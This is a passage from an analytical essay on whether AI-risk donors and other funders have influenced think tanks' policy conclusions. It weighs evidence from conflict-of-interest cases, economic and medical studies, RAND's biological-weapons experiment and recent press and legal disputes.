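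The government's repayment rebuts the simplest version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work in government. Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, but Georgetown at most lent the White House a month's salary at a time. If the government had paid nothing, a donor's grant might have covered a presidential adviser's salary, as grants apparently did for some of Schmidt's beneficiaries.

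An assignee can still have a conflict of interest after the question of who pays his salary is settled. OPM advises that an IPA agreement should guarantee the employee's old job or a comparable one, so an assignee normally has a reason to care how his old employer is doing. For a CSET scholar, that meant caring whether Open Philanthropy kept supporting the centre. Conflict-of-interest law would have kept Buchanan away from matters that affected Georgetown's finances, but not from those that affected Open Philanthropy's aims or Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic. However, Buchanan was a professor on leave, so his tie to Open Philanthropy was weak if Georgetown would have kept him whatever happened to CSET.

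The Examiner's main example is the restriction of chip exports to China, which Buchanan reportedly played a key role in designing. In 2025, Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter urging it to keep the controls. The letter shows that the company supported the policy years after Buchanan joined the White House, but not that the company or its investors had asked him for it. Anthropic was new when he arrived, and many people with no connection to the company wanted the same controls on national security grounds.

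Matheny's choice of Buchanan is harder to set aside. He recruited him from the centre he had founded, which had one dominant donor, and did not need to hold an open competition. Buchanan was well qualified, and a new official naturally calls on people whose work he knows. But if several officials do the same, the government ends up hearing from a small circle that one donor helped to build, even though every salary is properly accounted for. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

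Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. Nothing in the published account contradicts him. Agencies could make such assurances easier to check by publishing each IPA agreement when the assignment starts and naming any donor that supplies more than, say, a fifth of the budget of the person's home unit. In Buchanan's case, that would have made the information public about five years before a reporter obtained it.

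## How to test whether money changed the conclusions

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued for licensing advanced AI after Open Philanthropy had paid for his work, and some people at Open Philanthropy favoured the same policy. Open Philanthropy may have funded him because he already held similar views, or he may have warmed to licensing partly because a past and possible future funder liked it. Someone who reads only what he published after the grant can't tell which happened.

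Foundations tend to think well of people who agree with them, so we should expect donors and the think tanks they fund to agree even if no gift has ever changed anyone's mind. To tell whether money changed a think tank's conclusions, a reader needs evidence that would look different if the donor had only picked people who already agreed.

### Comparisons that separate selection from influence

| Comparison | If the donor only selected | If the money had influence | What can mislead |
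|---|---|---|---|
| One scholar before and after a grant | Her views stay put | Her views move towards the donor's | News can change everyone's mind at once |
| Funded and unfunded scholars in one institution | They differed before the grant | A gap opens after it | Unfunded colleagues may protect the donor too |
| Drafts before and after the donor comments | The conclusions survive | The conclusions soften | Self-censorship leaves no draft |
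| Findings against the donor's interest | They appear as often as elsewhere | They are rare or buried | Some donors want to hear bad news |

Leaked drafts are the most direct evidence, but they are rare. According to the Quincy Institute, the Atlantic Council's report on Iran included some of the Emirati ambassador's smaller changes but kept its main argument. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had once received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, made a larger change without any recorded request. Its first draft of a statement on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi called for consequences for Saudi Arabia, an Emirati ally. After staff discussed the draft by email, the statement called only for "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The emails prove that the text was softened, but the staff may have done this to protect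 a donor or because they thought the first version was unwise.

Donors can influence a institution's conclusions by influencing whom it hires. *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence* examines 72 agreements that the Charles Koch Foundation, a funder of free-market scholarship, signed with academic institutions between 1990 and 2024. Most of those signed through 2013 let donors sit on the committees that hired faculty. An economist hired this way may be sincere, but the donor has still changed what the university teaches. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear policy in Paris, made the same point about think tanks at a Quincy Institute panel in 2025. He thinks analysts usually believe what they write, which is how defenders often answer questions about money. But if a think tank hires people because their views suit a funder, the funding has had an effect.

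A test of whether money changed a think tank's conclusions should look separately for scholars who changed their minds, new hires who already agreed with the donor, and a shift in the subjects that people study.

### Corporate gifts and federal rules

The best design so far comes from economists who studied companies. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it must accept public comments, and it publishes them. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched the comments filed between 2003 and 2016 with the gifts that large American companies' foundations had made to nonprofits. They then estimated an equation of this form for every possible pair of company and nonprofit in every year:

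*both comment on the same rule = the pair's usual tendency + the year's general level + β × recent gift + error*

The design is strong because the first term on the right controls for lasting similarities between a company and a charity. Drug companies tend to fund health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules, whether or not the gifts change anything. β therefore measures only whether a given company and charity comment together more often in the year of a gift or the year after than they do at other times.

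In an average year, 0.175 percent of all possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A recent gift from the company to the nonprofit raised the chance by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent of the average. The rise was 46 percent when Bertrand and colleagues also allowed for years in which a particular company or nonprofit was unusually active. In this stricter analysis, gifts made in the year after the comments showed no such link, which counts against the idea that companies were rewarding nonprofits for comments they had already made.

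The economists also measured how similar the comments were, based on the words they contained. After a gift, a nonprofit's comment was about 6 percent of a standard deviation more similar to its donor's than was usual for that pair. The shift is small, and the estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The study provides much stronger evidence that gifts affect which nonprofits comment than that gifts affect what those nonprofits write.

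*Hall of Mirrors* offers two explanations. Nonprofits may sell their comments, or companies may find nonprofits that already agree with them and give them money to comment. Its authors doubt that the second can explain everything, because a company would have to find a new point of agreement with a nonprofit just as each rule came up. One example looks more like a purchase. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, with no formal conditions, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but then began to call the evidence "unclear". This is a single case, and an association can revise its reading of the science for other reasons, but readers should look for this kind of before-and-after evidence.

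The method would work less well on AI-risk grants, because a company's interest in a rule begins on a known date, when the agency proposes it, whereas a foundation that fears an AI catastrophe wants roughly the same thing every year. The study also covers all kinds of nonprofits, not just think tanks.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on foreign governments' gifts to think tanks. The closest work, ProMarket's *Foreign Influence Benefits Foreign Firms and Governments* (2023), presents a dataset of more than 12,000 FARA filings that Marco Grotteria, Max Miller and S Lakshmi Naaraayanan built to study foreign lobbying of American legislators. A gift to a think tank usually produces no such filing. Twelve years after the investigation into Norway and Qatar, the evidence against foreign money still consists of documents and testimony about particular institutions.

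### What nuclear analysts told interviewers

Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland instead interviewed analysts and grant managers, and traced the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy think tanks. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they describe direct censorship as rare, though one analyst lost a whole project after a major funder intervened. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) reports that one think tank went bankrupt when a government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons cancelled its funding. A former employee was sure the government cancelled it because of the think tank's critical work.

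Self-censorship was far more common. Responsible Statecraft reports that nearly all the analysts admitted to it, though the researchers wrote "most" in their own summary. Several analysts feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare funders away. A grant manager at a company that helps to make nuclear weapons said of grantees' research, "If I wanted substantial, solid analysis, I would go elsewhere", and hoped that grantees would think twice before harming the company's interests.

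Insiders can report on papers that nobody wrote, which no study of published documents could detect. Their accounts are good evidence that self-censorship happens, but poor evidence of how much it changes the field's conclusions. Analysts with a grievance may have been readier to talk, and a former employee may not know the real reason a government withdrew. The sample also had no comparison group, because all 45 think tanks acknowledged money from nuclear contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. The interviews therefore couldn't show whether analysts at think tanks that refuse such money also hold back, perhaps to keep their access to officials.

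Responsible Statecraft quotes the study as advising readers to treat think tanks with large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations". The evidence better supports the more moderate view in Egeland and Pelopidas's own essay. They value the work of many of these think tanks and worry mainly about how funding affects the field as a whole.

### Quincy on Ukraine and Iran

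The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* counted how often three large American newspapers mentioned 33 foreign policy think tanks in articles about American arms and the war in Ukraine from March 2022 to January 2023. Of 1,247 mentions, 1,064 were of think tanks that received money from the Pentagon or its contractors, which gives the widely repeated figure of 85 percent.

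But 21 of the 27 think tanks whose donors Quincy could identify, or 78 percent, took such money. Reporters picking at random among those 27 would therefore have chosen one that took it about 78 percent of the time. Leaving out think tanks with unknown donors, they actually did so 88 percent of the time. Size could account for the difference of about ten percentage points, because large think tanks attract more reporters and more donors of every kind.

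The 85 percent also depends on which think tanks count as "defence-funded". The Carnegie Endowment is included, although it gets less than 1 percent of its money from contractors. Quincy also found no support for more arms spending in the Carnegie mentions it read. Reclassifying Carnegie's 109 mentions as not defence-funded lowers the share to 77 percent. RAND is included because it works for the Pentagon, although it refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon.

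Quincy also read some of the think tanks' publications and found that those with defence funding were more likely to favour military aid. This is more relevant than the count of mentions, but the think tanks also have different purposes. Human Rights Watch, for example, documented Russian war crimes rather than recommending military aid, and it would probably have done so whoever funded it.

The Heritage Foundation's case comes closer to a proper test. Heritage was among the larger recipients of defence money from 2014 to 2018 and later stopped taking it, after which the Quincy Institute detected more independence in its work. But Heritage may have criticised contractors because it no longer needed them, or it may have changed its politics first and then given up their money. Dated records of its positions from before the decision would help to settle which happened. The Quincy Institute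 acknowledges that it found a correlation without establishing a cause.

The Quincy Institute was less careful in 2026. According to its updated tracker, leading think tanks received gifts of more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. When it announced these totals, Quincy suggested that the money "might explain" why so many of the think tanks backed the American war on Iran. The announcement doesn't say how many think tanks supported or opposed the war, or compare those that received more of the money with those that received less. It names three hawkish institutions that reveal no donors. Two of them, the American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, have policies against taking foreign-government money, according to Quincy's own brief from the year before. If they keep to those policies, the $25 million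 cannot explain what they said about Iran. Contractors' money might explain it, but nobody has tested that.

### What medicine has learned

Medical research offers the strongest evidence from another field, because many trials measure the same kind of thing and have named sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer with studies paid for by others. According to its abstract, the manufacturers' studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often. If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 in 100 manufacturers' studies to favour it.

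Selection could also produce this, because a company may pay for trials mainly of drugs that it has good reason to think will work. But the review also found that studies' conclusions matched their results less often when industry paid, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. Choosing promising drugs would explain better results, but not conclusions that go beyond those results.

Another review, *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*, found a similar pattern in articles that summarise many trials. Those with financial conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as those without (ratio 1.98, margin of error 1.26 to 3.11). Their results showed no such difference, though only two studies had checked.

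Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can bias a study, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the write-up. A think tank's donor could use most of them. The size of the effect may not be the same, since a manufacturer has a product to sell and a foundation usually doesn't. Most think-tank papers also contain arguments, with no measured result to check the conclusion against. When a think tank does run an experiment, the test used in medicine applies directly.

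### Licensing and the biology experiment

Licensing is the clearest case in which grantees' recommendations matched a donor's. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy, including a licence for developing the most advanced models. That month Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND, where Jeff Alstott was circulating his own licensing plan.

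The dates make it unlikely that the gift changed Alstott's mind. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he already had a detailed proposal by 19 April, so he had probably begun work before the money came. Selection fits better, though it may have been indirect, since Open Philanthropy trusted Matheny, who had worked with Alstott in the White House. The dates can't rule out that RAND hoped for the gift before it arrived.

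The record is less helpful for Scharre. Hardly anyone was discussing licences for general-purpose models before 2020, so his not discussing them before the grant proves nothing. A better test would compare whether similar defence scholars without AI-risk funding came to support licensing in 2023 at the same rate as those with it. Some people outside Open Philanthropy's circle certainly supported licensing that year, including Senator Josh Hawley.

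RAND's research on biological weapons provides evidence that money did not change the conclusions. An interim report in October 2023 warned that language models could help someone plan an attack, which matched the fears of a donor that had just given RAND money for both AI and biosecurity. The results of the full experiment, which Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published in January 2024, did not match those fears.

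In its main comparison, twelve teams of three people each played attackers in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored their plans for feasibility. The teams with a language model did not score significantly higher, and the researchers concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack.

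The experiment compared four teams with eight, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of nearly two standard deviations. It could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models, and the researchers urged others to keep testing as models improved.

The study does, however, provide some evidence about the donor's influence. RAND published a result that made AI look less dangerous, even though its president shared Open Philanthropy's concerns and controlled its gifts to RAND. The study's conclusion also matched its result, a check that industry-funded drug studies fail more often than other drug studies. But this evidence is limited. Open Philanthropy says it is unsure which AI policies would help, so it has reason to want a true answer even if that answer is reassuring. The study also shows only that RAND could publish one unwelcome finding, not whether anyone there has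 withheld another.

The result applies to models from 2023. A week later OpenAI reported a trial with 100 biology experts and students, in which GPT-4 gave a slight benefit that was not statistically significant. By May 2025, in a small trial by Anthropic, people who planned with Claude Opus 4 had scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, and the company released the model with stricter safeguards. AI seemed to help less with laboratory work. That summer the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those without, but models have improved a great deal since then.

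RAND's researchers also changed their view. In 2025, two of them argued that current models did increase the risk of biological weapons. That was closer to the donor's concerns, but it also followed the evidence from other groups, so we can learn very little from it about the effect of the money.

### Whether other harms were crowded out

Even if every paper at RAND and CSET were honest, the grants could still have changed which topics Congress heard about. Saleem Ali made a similar point about Brookings's work in Doha when he told Lipton and colleagues that its readers were "not getting the full story".

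Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian made this argument about AI in 2023. Raji said the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing", in which AI systems already spread bias and misinformation and weaken copyright and privacy. She expected this focus to lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Venkatasubramanian asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and on what basis anyone claimed to know.

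RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects. CSET's Tessa Baker pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Both replies are about what think tanks can do, so they don't address Venkatasubramanian's worry that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes him asking, "if you only have one shot, what do you do?"

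His argument has two steps. The first is that the grants increased the amount of work on catastrophic risk, which is nearly certain because that was their purpose. *Hall of Mirrors* adds that the extra work misleads officials when they don't know that the groups raising a concern share a donor, so disclosure can reduce the error. Some donors understand this. Bertrand and colleagues quote a leaked email in which a Monsanto executive, planning outside support for the company's weedkiller, wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

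The second step in the critics' argument is that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to everything else. The limited evidence goes against them. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators may behave differently because, unlike survey respondents, they have to divide a limited number of hearing days among issues.

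Federal policy also doesn't fit the strong version of the argument, that the donor's money captured the agenda. The executive order that RAND helped to write also had sections on civil rights, privacy and workers. Congress did not enact licensing, but it did pass the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. That law deals with a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-made fakes.

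A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Congress might have passed a law on biased algorithms if fewer experts had talked about extinction. But Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before CSET opened, and technology companies had lobbied on privacy throughout, so AI-risk grants are at best one of several explanations for the lack of a law. Going further would require at least a count of what AI think tanks wrote about before and after the grants, and nobody has published one.

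### A study that could settle it

No published study can show whether AI-risk money changed AI think tanks' conclusions, because none compares scholars' conclusions before and after a grant, or with those of similar scholars who had no such grant.

Part of the groundwork exists in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026), which analyses think tanks' policy documents and their citations, with measures of each institution's ideology, revenue, age, location and output. A researcher could select the documents on AI since about 2015 from a collection like this and add the dates and amounts of grants from Coefficient Giving's database and Good Ventures' tax returns. Readers who did not know the author, the institution or the funder would record each document's subject and its position on a fixed list of questions, such as licensing, export controls and algorithmic discrimination.

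The researchers would then need to separate changed minds from new staff. Suppose that a think tank's views on licensing looked like this:

| | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten scholars | 3 in favour | 4 in favour |
| Ten new scholars | | 8 in favour |
| Whole institution | 30 percent | 60 percent |

Support has doubled from 30 to 60 percent. If none of the original scholars had changed position, it would have risen to 55 percent, so hiring accounts for 25 of the 30 points and a changed mind for only 5. Even those 5 points may be unrelated to the donor. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months before RAND's first AI gift, and it changed many people's views about AI. If support among scholars at think tanks without AI-risk money also rose from three in ten to four in ten, there would be no sign that the grant had influenced anyone.

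Coefficient Giving could make a better comparison possible, because only it knows which proposals it nearly funded. Scholars who just missed a grant presumably appealed to the donor almost as much as those who just got one. If the two groups' conclusions later diverged, the donor's choice of whom to fund would be a poor explanation. CSET could provide a test of what happens when funding ends. Its large grants from Open Philanthropy were meant to last through 2025. If they are not renewed, the subjects CSET studies in 2027 and after should show how much its choice of subjects had depended on the grants.

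Only a handful of AI think tanks have received large grants, so the study could miss a moderate effect. The researchers could at least check whether a result was a fluke by randomly reassigning the grants among think tanks thousands of times and counting how often an equally large change appeared. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* uses a similar method, with 10,000 reshuffles. Think tanks also rarely publish what each programme receives, and even more rarely who paid for a particular report, as Responsible Statecraft (2021) found in nuclear policy. General support may not be tied to any programme or report, in which case the study would have to treat everyone in the unit as funded.

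Documents would also miss the papers that scholars decided not to write. To learn about those, the researchers would have to ask randomly chosen staff at think tanks with and without AI-risk money the same confidential questions, including whether they had ever dropped a topic because of a funder. That would supply the comparison that the nuclear interviews lacked, and it would cost far less than most of the grants in question.

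## Whether AI-risk money was held to the same standard

No study settles how funding affected think tanks' conclusions, so it is unfair for critics to demand that RAND or CSET prove they weren't influenced when nobody demands this of Brookings. Critics can still ask whether reporters and Congress responded the same way to similar facts. The table gives those facts for four kinds of funding, using the best-documented cases, which may not be typical.

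| Money from | Disclosure by donor and recipient | Share of budget | Terms | What the donor gains | Staff in government | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | Recipients list many gifts, but Norway's terms emerged only through its own records law | Qatar gave under 4 percent of Brookings's revenue, but probably far more of its Doha centre's | Norway's agreement named a spending target | Standing in Washington, or a change in American policy | None known in the Norway and Qatar cases | A House witness rule in 2015 and several bills since 2025 |
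| Defence contractors | Companies need not publish gifts; some recipients list them in bands | Large contractors together gave CNAS about a tenth of its budget | Mostly unpublished | Weapons sales | A government laboratory's contractor paid a Senate fellow | One House committee asks witnesses about contractors |
| Technology companies | Companies need not publish gifts; New America now lists amounts | Companies of all kinds supplied 12 percent of New America's revenue in 2016 | Mostly unpublished | Favourable rules for their products | Eric Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid White House staff | Senator Cruz's 2024 inquiry named Schmidt |
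| AI-risk foundations | The main donor publishes its grants; recipients disclose unevenly | Open Philanthropy supplied 82 to 95 percent of gifts to CSET through 2023, but little of RAND's income | General or discretionary for the largest grants | Policies the donor believes in; its backer also held Anthropic shares | Horizon fellows in Congress and agencies | Cruz's 2024 letters to four agencies and RAND |

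AI-risk money does best on disclosure and worst on concentration. The large contractors together gave about $1.3 million a year of CNAS's roughly $13 million budget, whereas one donor supplied most of CSET's money. Gift terms are harder to compare because contractors and technology companies publish few of them. Nobody outside CNAS can tell whether Amazon's gift has tighter or looser conditions than Good Ventures' gifts to RAND.

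Technology donors have at least as long a record of placing staff. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counts at least 24 fellows in influential government posts through a Federation of American Scientists initiative, of which Schmidt was a primary benefactor. By November 2025, Horizon had placed 15 fellows in congressional offices and others in agencies.

### CSET's quiet years

When CSET opened in 2019, think tanks had accepted for years that they should not rely on one donor. Brookings had faced a front-page investigation over funding from a government that supplied under 4 percent of its revenue. CSET got nearly all its funding from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said so on its website. Yet critical reporting from 2019 to 2022 on CSET's donor is hard to find. Georgetown's student newspaper covered the 2021 grant, and the first investigation to attract wide attention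 was Politico's in October 2023.

Watchdogs focused on other donors in those years. Responsible Statecraft criticised CNAS over its corporate supporters in 2021, and Winters described Schmidt's payments to White House staff in 2022. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe probably seemed too eccentric to matter. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Congress was soon discussing rules that could cost companies a lot, and reporters had a reason to look at effective altruism's other rich donors.

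For about four years, CSET faced a much gentler standard than Brookings had, so AI-risk money hasn't always faced a harsher one. The later attention may have done some good, since CSET promised in its annual report for 2023 to diversify its funding.

Some of the first coverage compared AI-risk grants with corporate lobbying. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, set Politico's findings beside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. That was almost five times what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in an average year. But she also described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence, even though it had published its grant for the fellowship.

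### What AI companies give think tanks

AI companies fund some of the same think tanks. Their two largest known gifts, from Google.org to CSET and from Amazon to CNAS, total at least $1.5 million. The published bands for these gifts have no upper limit, so nobody can compare the industry's total with Coefficient Giving's. Investors' gifts are even harder to trace because venture capital firms don't have to publish them.

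Anthropic's $200 million programme for workers displaced by AI, which starts with research, drew at least one objection. Criticism of the gifts to CSET and CNAS is much harder to find, and no congressional letter about them is known. This is only weak evidence of favouritism, because company gifts leave few records for reporters to follow.

Nvidia's gifts to CSET and CNAS are a good test of consistency. Both think tanks study restrictions on chip exports to China, which reduce Nvidia's sales. When Senator Jim Banks introduced his bill on chip sales in 2025, the Washington Examiner asked his office about its Horizon fellow. The newspaper also reported that the office had worked with the staff of Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The question about the fellow was reasonable, but someone who suspects a donor behind the case for export controls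 should also check what Nvidia's grantees have written about the controls.

### Sacks and the billion-dollar map

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, accused AI-risk donors of deceiving the country, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

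Sacks's evidence that the money worked was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence of what the grants did. A better test would compare American opinion with opinion in other rich democracies where these donors spent little, or track American opinion as the spending grew.

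Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a good reason to doubt that donors had manufactured public fear of AI. Most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors mostly talk about extinction. If the donors had manufactured the fear, we would expect the public to worry more about extinction.

Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim, that the field is "top down" rather than grassroots, is better supported, since a few donors supply much of its money. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits of AI, which doesn't dispute that funding is concentrated. Roytburg correctly notes that groups on the map may share language without coordinating, but hundreds of groups can make their own decisions and still depend on a few donors for their salaries.

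The totals in circulation have kept growing, but they cover different things, so they don't show a rise in funding. Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 gave a total of nearly $3 billion. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claimed $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Weiss-Blatt's first total was for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, and the groups on that map ranged from university laboratories to blogs. The Bull Moose total also includes left-of-centre political causes, lobbying and general grantmaking.

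Neither kind of total measures think-tank funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and its AI gifts to RAND come to about $134 million over seven years. Even if the $3 billion map includes all of that money, it makes up less than 5 percent of the total. Such a map may also mix promises with payments, or count a grant twice when one charity passes the money to another.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used subpoenas to ask nonprofits about their funders. At least seven that had criticised the company received them in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit business. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* lists the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, an advocacy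 group that works on AI laws, among the recipients.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas that August, one for the organisation and one for himself (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). In a statement reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin conceded that OpenAI's questions about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk might have been in good faith. But OpenAI also wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California bill that set transparency rules for large AI companies and protected whistleblowers. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode or been behind the bill.

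Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports that he considered sending a sheriff's deputy with the papers standard procedure. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

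Kwon's stated aim is legitimate, because legislators ought to know if a rival is secretly paying for attacks on OpenAI. But messages about a bill are an indirect way to learn who funds a group, and Encode's founder had already said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* later found two more gifts, of $125,000 and $100,000, in tax documents for 2024. None of this money came from Musk, although those records may not cover every donor.

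The demands also did harm. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI that received a subpoena, said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the news coverage. A think tank could decline to answer reporters' hard questions about Norway and Lennar, whereas OpenAI could use legal force and had a direct interest in the laws its critics wanted.

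NBC's story about the subpoenas had a conflict of interest too. A fellow of the Tarbell Center wrote it, and Tarbell receives money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. NBC disclosed this to its readers.

### The Washington Examiner's articles

That detail comes from the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, one of a series of articles the conservative newspaper ran from November 2025 through 2026. Tarbell pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian, and Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The fellowship grew from seven places in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that it keeps strict editorial independence from its donors and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell.

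The Examiner found that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation, but it didn't compare them with other reporters on the same beat. It also counted as signs of the donors' influence stories on deepfakes, biased models and data centres' energy use. These are much the same present-day harms that Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian accuse the donor of pushing aside. Critics have thus treated both coverage and neglect of these harms as evidence of the donor's influence, so none of them has found a way to measure it.

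In March 2026 the Washington Examiner looked at two groups behind HB 286, a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. Encode had given $10,000 to the campaign of the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, shortly before he introduced it. The other group, the Secure AI Project, had hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. Both helped commission a favourable poll. Readers should know all of this, especially the gift to the sponsor's campaign.

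The article's evidence linking the Secure AI Project to Moskovitz is much weaker. It consists of two of the group's leaders having once worked at Open Philanthropy, and the article names no grant from him to the group. The article also cites the pronouns in Encode employees' LinkedIn profiles as a sign of their politics, which is not evidence of who controls their work. Both groups replied that they work with legislators of either party.

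The May article was about Humans First, a campaign led by Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter. The campaign grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received early money from Open Philanthropy. Critics suspected that AI-risk donors were using Kremer to make their cause look conservative, and the Bull Moose Project made a similar charge about Republican lobbyists. Kremer said that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the center before she joined. Others in the AI safety field complain that Moskovitz won't fund anything associated with the right. Both complaints could be true if he tolerates Republican lobbyists but avoids openly conservative research. Neither side has published the grants that would show whether he does.

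Three more attacks appeared within eight days in September 2026. On X, Bass (2026) urged Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". Crozier's Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), took up a similar theme. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation. It attacked METR for, among other things, working with RAND. RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, which counts against the view that Moskovitz controls it.

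### Election money

Campaign money follows different rules from research grants. Charities may not support candidates, so neither Good Ventures nor CSET could legally pay for an election advertisement. Companies and individuals may give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which are political committees that must name their donors. They may also give to "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors.

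The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (29 September 2026) found that AI companies, their leaders and their investors had given more than $180 million to such groups before the midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The total, given in one election cycle, exceeds the $134 million that CSET and RAND received for AI work in seven years.

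The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show which kind of money bought more influence. Super PACs openly try to elect candidates, while a think tank's influence depends on officials believing it is impartial. A smaller sum could therefore matter more at a think tank.

The $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which also backs Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, so the total should not be treated as a fund against regulation. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Public First had just given $3 million to a super PAC for Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has long worked on AI safety. Leading the Future, the main super PAC against strict rules, had launched with more than $100 million in backing but had spent only $28.4 million, and it received no new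 donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Curi (2026) reported the same trend that week in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

Critics of the industry have examined its political spending closely but paid much less attention to its gifts to think tanks. The reverse was true of AI-risk donors until this year, since most of the early criticism was about grants and fellows.

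### Who objected, and what they wanted

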